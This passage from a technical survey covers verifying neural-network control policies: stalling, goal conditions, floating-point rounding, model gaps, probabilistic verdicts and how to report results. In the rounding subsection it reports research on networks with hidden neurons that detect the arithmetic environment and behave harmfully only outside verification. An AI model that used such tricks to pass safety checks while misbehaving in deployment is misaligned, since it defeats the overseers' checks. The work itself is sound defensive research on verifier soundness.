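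The bounded check should use the same network solver as the abstraction, with tight bounds on the neurons and reuse of earlier steps. Running two or three different solvers in parallel would reduce the effect of luck, which was large on Transport. Sampling should run for a few minutes before either method to remove policies with obvious failures.

The experiments would also need to change. Several trained policies for each network size and repeated runs of each tool would separate the effect of size from chance. Reports should give the number of reachable states wherever enumeration finishes, since the nominal size of a state space can be millions of times larger. They should also state how many steps the farthest reachable state is from the start set, so that readers can judge what a bounded check of a given length covers.

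No group outside Saarland University seems to have repeated these comparisons. Mazouni and colleagues report in their review that the abstraction was more widely applicable than the two 2022 baselines, but they did not rerun the experiments. The table of tools in the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues leaves out policy predicate abstraction. The study by Putrich and colleagues comes from the same university, shares an author with the earlier work and builds on its code. It also tested different policies and did not include enumeration or a bounded check.

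The materials for an independent test are available. Vinzent's list of publications links to the tools and technical reports for the 2023 and 2026 studies, and the 2022 paper gives an address for its tool and experiments. A test could sensibly start with the 12 cost-ignoring policies from 2023. A short program that removes the costs and evaluates each network at most 695,417 times could confirm or correct the ten published verdicts and settle the two still open.

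## Checking that a verdict means what it says

A verifier can run without errors and still give a misleading verdict, because the policy or environment it checked may differ from the real one. Users can also easily mistake an unfinished run for a proof.

### Policies that stall

Under the definition used so far, a run ends when the policy picks an action that no operator can carry out. Suppose the cart always starts at x = 0, where it can't move left, and its network chooses left there but right everywhere else. The run ends before the cart moves, so every method would correctly find the policy safe. But if the controller skips impossible actions, the cart goes right and drives to the end of the track.

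Vinzent and Hoffmann found a real case of this in 2024 when they checked the same trained policies with and without applicability filtering, which limits the policy's choice to actions that are possible in the current state. The cost-ignoring 8-puzzle policy with 32 neurons per layer was safe without the filter and unsafe with it. They attribute the difference to stalling, and suspect that stalling also affects other 8-puzzle policies whose unfiltered checks did not finish.

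The 2023 results support this suspicion for the 64-neuron cost-ignoring policy, which was safe without the filter in 2023 and unsafe with it in 2024. Both of the 2023 safety proofs for the 8-puzzle therefore seem to depend on stalling. The filter changed no known verdicts in Blocksworld or Transport. Vinzent and Hoffmann trained all these policies without the filter. Adding it makes the network act where it previously stopped, so the version to verify is the one that will be deployed.

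In enumeration, the filter takes almost no extra work, because the program can check the guards before it compares the outputs. In a solver's formula, the filter adds an "or" to every comparison. For example, the condition for the cart's policy to choose right changes from "right > left" to "right is possible, and either right > left or x = 0", because the cart cannot go left at x = 0.

These conditions grow quickly when many operators share a label. A label is impossible only if all its guards fail, and a guard fails if any of its constraints does. With eight operators and three constraints per guard, there are 3^8 = 6,561 combinations of failing constraints. Vinzent and Hoffmann avoid listing them by writing one condition per operator, each with four alternatives. They also drop alternatives that cannot occur in the current group of states. For example, the cart can always go left at x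 = 8, so only the comparison of outputs remains.

The table shows running times for cost-ignoring policies with 16 neurons per layer.

| Task | No filter | Filter, plain encoding | Filter, improved encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 5 s | 8,550 s | 17 s |
| 6 blocks | 98 s | not finished | 22,756 s |
| 8 blocks | 7,918 s | not finished | not finished |

An enumerator can check for stalling directly by counting the reachable states where the run stops short of the goal. But a filtered policy can avoid stalling and still be useless. The original cart never stalls, but it moves back and forth between 5 and 6 forever. Vinzent and Hoffmann leave it to future work to prove that a policy eventually reaches its goal.

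#### Stopping at the goal

The 2024 study also switched to a reach-avoid definition, in which a run stops at the goal. A policy is therefore unsafe only if it can reach an unsafe state before any goal state. To encode this, Vinzent and Hoffmann added "not at the goal" to every guard and to the unsafety condition. The change altered no verdicts on their benchmarks and increased the running time only slightly.

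The goal condition can change the verdict in other cases. If the goal is x = 6, the cart that always goes right counts as safe, but this is correct only if something actually switches the controller off there. The definition also ignores unsafe states that are also goal states. With a goal of x = 10, the same cart would count as safe even though it hits the end of the track, so users should check that the goal and unsafe conditions do not overlap.

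### Rounding

Solvers usually treat a network as a function on exact numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2^24 (about 16.8 million) it can represent only even numbers, and adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again.

The order of additions therefore matters. Suppose that at x = 7 the cart's network computes its output for left as the sum of 2^24, 1, 1, 1 and −2^24, which should be 3. Adding the numbers in that order gives 0, because each 1 is lost to rounding. Adding the three ones first gives 3, then 2^24 + 3 rounds to 2^24 + 4, and the final result is 4. The output for right is 1.5, so a cart that starts at x = 7 drives to the end of the track with the first order and turns back with the second. Both programs would count as safe in a proof that uses exact numbers.

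The order of additions can change without anyone editing the program. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that software often splits long sums among processor cores when a batch is small, but gives each core whole sums when it is large. A repeated calculation therefore usually gives identical results with the same batch, but may not if the batch size changes. *Numerical accuracy* (2021), from the documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch, also warns that results can differ between software releases and between CPUs and GPUs.

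#### Verified networks that misbehave

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that an attacker can exploit differences in arithmetic between the verification and deployment environments. They built networks with hidden neurons that detect the number format or the order of additions and change the network's behaviour in response. For example, a neuron can detect the format by computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 0 in 32-bit floating point and 1 in 64-bit. The harmful behaviour appears only in particular environments, typically not the one used for verification. They conclude that no state-of-the-art verifier they know of guarantees the safety of deployed networks.

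Some verifiers allow for rounding by computing an interval that must contain the exact result, but that interval can still miss the result a program computes. In an example from Szász (2025), a verifier using 64-bit numbers adds 1 and 1, then adds 2^53, and gets an interval that contains only 2^53 + 2. A program that starts with 2^53 and adds the ones separately loses each to rounding and gets 2^53, which is outside the interval. In its slides, Continental (2026), a car-parts company that supports the research, announces an algorithm that can handle different orders of addition.

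Networks that nobody has tampered with seem much less vulnerable. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a tool that certifies that small changes to an image cannot alter its classification. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter in practice.

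Murray then added a constant of a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit-recognition network, and cancelled it in the next layer. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the tool still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual limit of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the limit that the network classified differently. A similar change to a network for colour photographs, with a constant of four million, produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

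These experiments concern single decisions. In a policy, one changed decision can lead to states that the proof does not cover.

#### Remedies for rounding

Enumeration avoids the mismatch only if it runs the deployed code on the same hardware with the same batch settings, which conflicts with the earlier advice to evaluate thousands of states at once. A practical compromise is to evaluate states in large batches, record the gap between the two highest outputs for each state, and then re-evaluate the states with small gaps one at a time on the deployed hardware.

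A standard bound on rounding error helps decide which gaps are small. When a program adds n products of 32-bit floating-point numbers, the error is at most about n × 2^−24 times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 64 products whose absolute values add to 100, this is about 0.0004. Errors from earlier layers increase the total. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking network computations across different hardware, combines such bounds with tighter limits based on measured errors.

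If batch sizes vary in use, the search can follow every action whose output is within the possible error of the highest output. A solver can do the same if the formula replaces right > left with right ≥ left − δ, where δ is the combined error bound for both outputs. A proof then covers every order of addition, but some reported violations may be false alarms.

Another option is to verify the network's actual program code. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% and wrong ones on 3%, so they are not yet reliable.

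### Gaps in the model

A proof covers only the outcomes in the model. Suppose a push on the real track occasionally carries the cart three positions to the right. The cart can then go from 5 to 8, and from there the policy drives it to the end. The model does not include this outcome, so every method would still prove the policy safe.

The model may also assume perfect sensors. If the cart's position reading can be off by one, the cart can again reach the end. At x = 6 a reading of 5 makes the policy choose right, and at x = 7 a reading of 8 does the same. An enumerator can account for sensor error by evaluating the network on every reading possible in each state.

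Runs recorded from the simulator or the real system can reveal outcomes that the model lacks. For each recorded state, action and next state, a program can check whether some operator in the model allows that step. Passing this test does not prove the model complete, because rare outcomes may not occur in the recordings.

The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is "extremely skeptical" that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. A proof about a model can still be useful, but it needs separate evidence that the model fits the real system.

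#### Worst case or probability

A model can also make a policy look less safe than it is, because in the worst-case reading even one very unlikely path to an unsafe state makes the policy unsafe. Vinzent and colleagues note that the policies for Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle were trained with random outcomes, while the earlier safety checks treated every outcome as always possible.

Their 2026 results show how much detail the worst-case reading loses. For the three unfiltered, cost-ignoring policies with four blocks, the highest probability of failure was between 0.37 and 0.41 with 16 neurons per layer, between 0.25 and 0.27 with 32, and between 0.17 and 0.19 with 64. All three are unsafe in the worst-case reading, though the largest network fails about half as often as the smallest. With a limit of 0.2, the largest counts as safe, so a verdict of this kind means little without a stated limit.

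Probabilities also depend on how long the policy runs. Suppose the three-position slip happens on average once in every 1,000 pushes to the right from x = 5. The chance of a crash is about 10% after 100 such pushes and 63% after 1,000. If the cart keeps moving back and forth forever, it will crash with probability 1.

A worst-case proof of safety holds whatever the probabilities are, as long as the model includes every possible outcome. A probabilistic verdict also depends on the probabilities in the model, which may be rough guesses. After a worst-case verdict of "unsafe", it is worth checking whether any policy could have been safe. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) presents methods for this. If no policy can avoid the unsafe states, retraining the network will not help, and the designers have to change the system, the set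 of start states or the model.

### Unfinished runs

Some results say much less than "safe" or "unsafe", and publications should keep them apart.

| Result | What it establishes | Details to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, with a path | the policy can fail in the model | the path, and whether it also fails in the simulator |
| Safe, search complete | no run of any length in the model is unsafe | number of reachable states, distance to the farthest |
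| Safe up to L steps | nothing about longer runs | L, and how long real runs last |
| Timeout | only what the tool had already proved | time limit, last horizon completed |
| Out of memory | only what the tool had already proved | memory limit, states stored, last distance completed |
| Probability interval | the failure probability lies within the bounds | both bounds, and any time limit reached |

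A breadth-first search that runs out of memory after checking every state within 40 steps of the start set has still proved the same thing as a bounded check with L = 40. For a search that handles one start state at a time, the report can list the start states it finished before running out of memory. If a search stored states by hashing, a "safe" verdict is subject to the caveat explained earlier.

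Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) mark timeouts and memory failures with the same symbol, so readers cannot tell whether more memory would have helped. The annual competition for neural-network verifiers discourages guessing by penalising wrong verdicts but not unfinished runs. In 2025, a correct verdict scored 10 points, a timeout, error or "unknown" scored 0, and a wrong verdict scored −150, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

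### A procedure for checking and reporting

The following tests catch many of these problems:

1. **Check that the formula allows runs at all.** Remove the unsafety condition and ask the solver for any run of L steps. If there is none, an UNSAT result for the full formula says nothing about safety. This exposes the mistake, described earlier, of checking only L = 110 for the cart that always goes right.
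2. **Introduce a known fault.** For example, the tool should find the eight-step crash of the cart that always goes right.
3. **Compare methods on a smaller instance.** A trained network has a fixed number of inputs, so it is easier to shrink the variables' ranges or the start set than to remove variables. Limiting the cart's counter to 9 leaves 70 reachable states, the farthest of them 13 steps from the start. Enumeration and the other method should agree on the verdict and on the length of the shortest violation, if there is one.
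4. **Replay every counterexample.** Run the deployed network in the real simulator, forcing the same random outcomes where possible, and compare each step. If the network chooses a different action, the likely causes are rounding, tie-breaking, the filter or a mistake in the encoding. If the action is the same but the next state differs, the model is wrong.

The verification competition uses a similar replay to settle disagreements. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run that input through the network themselves, ignoring the output the tool gave for it. Replay cannot expose a false proof of safety, so the comparison on a smaller instance is also necessary.

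Number formats should be recorded explicitly because the common format for verification queries has had no way to specify them. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) present a new version that can specify them. It also lets a query use the same network several times, which suits bounded checks because solvers can share bounds between the copies. They stress recording the versions of both the query format and the network format.

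A published verdict should come with:

- the start and unsafety conditions, and whether runs stop at the goal
- the number of decisions covered, or a statement that the proof covers runs of any length
- the tie-breaking rule, and whether the policy can choose impossible actions
- the outcomes in the model, with their probabilities if it uses any, and the assumed sensor errors
- the number format, software versions, batch size and hardware, both for the check and for the deployed policy
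- the time and memory limits, and the reason each unfinished run stopped
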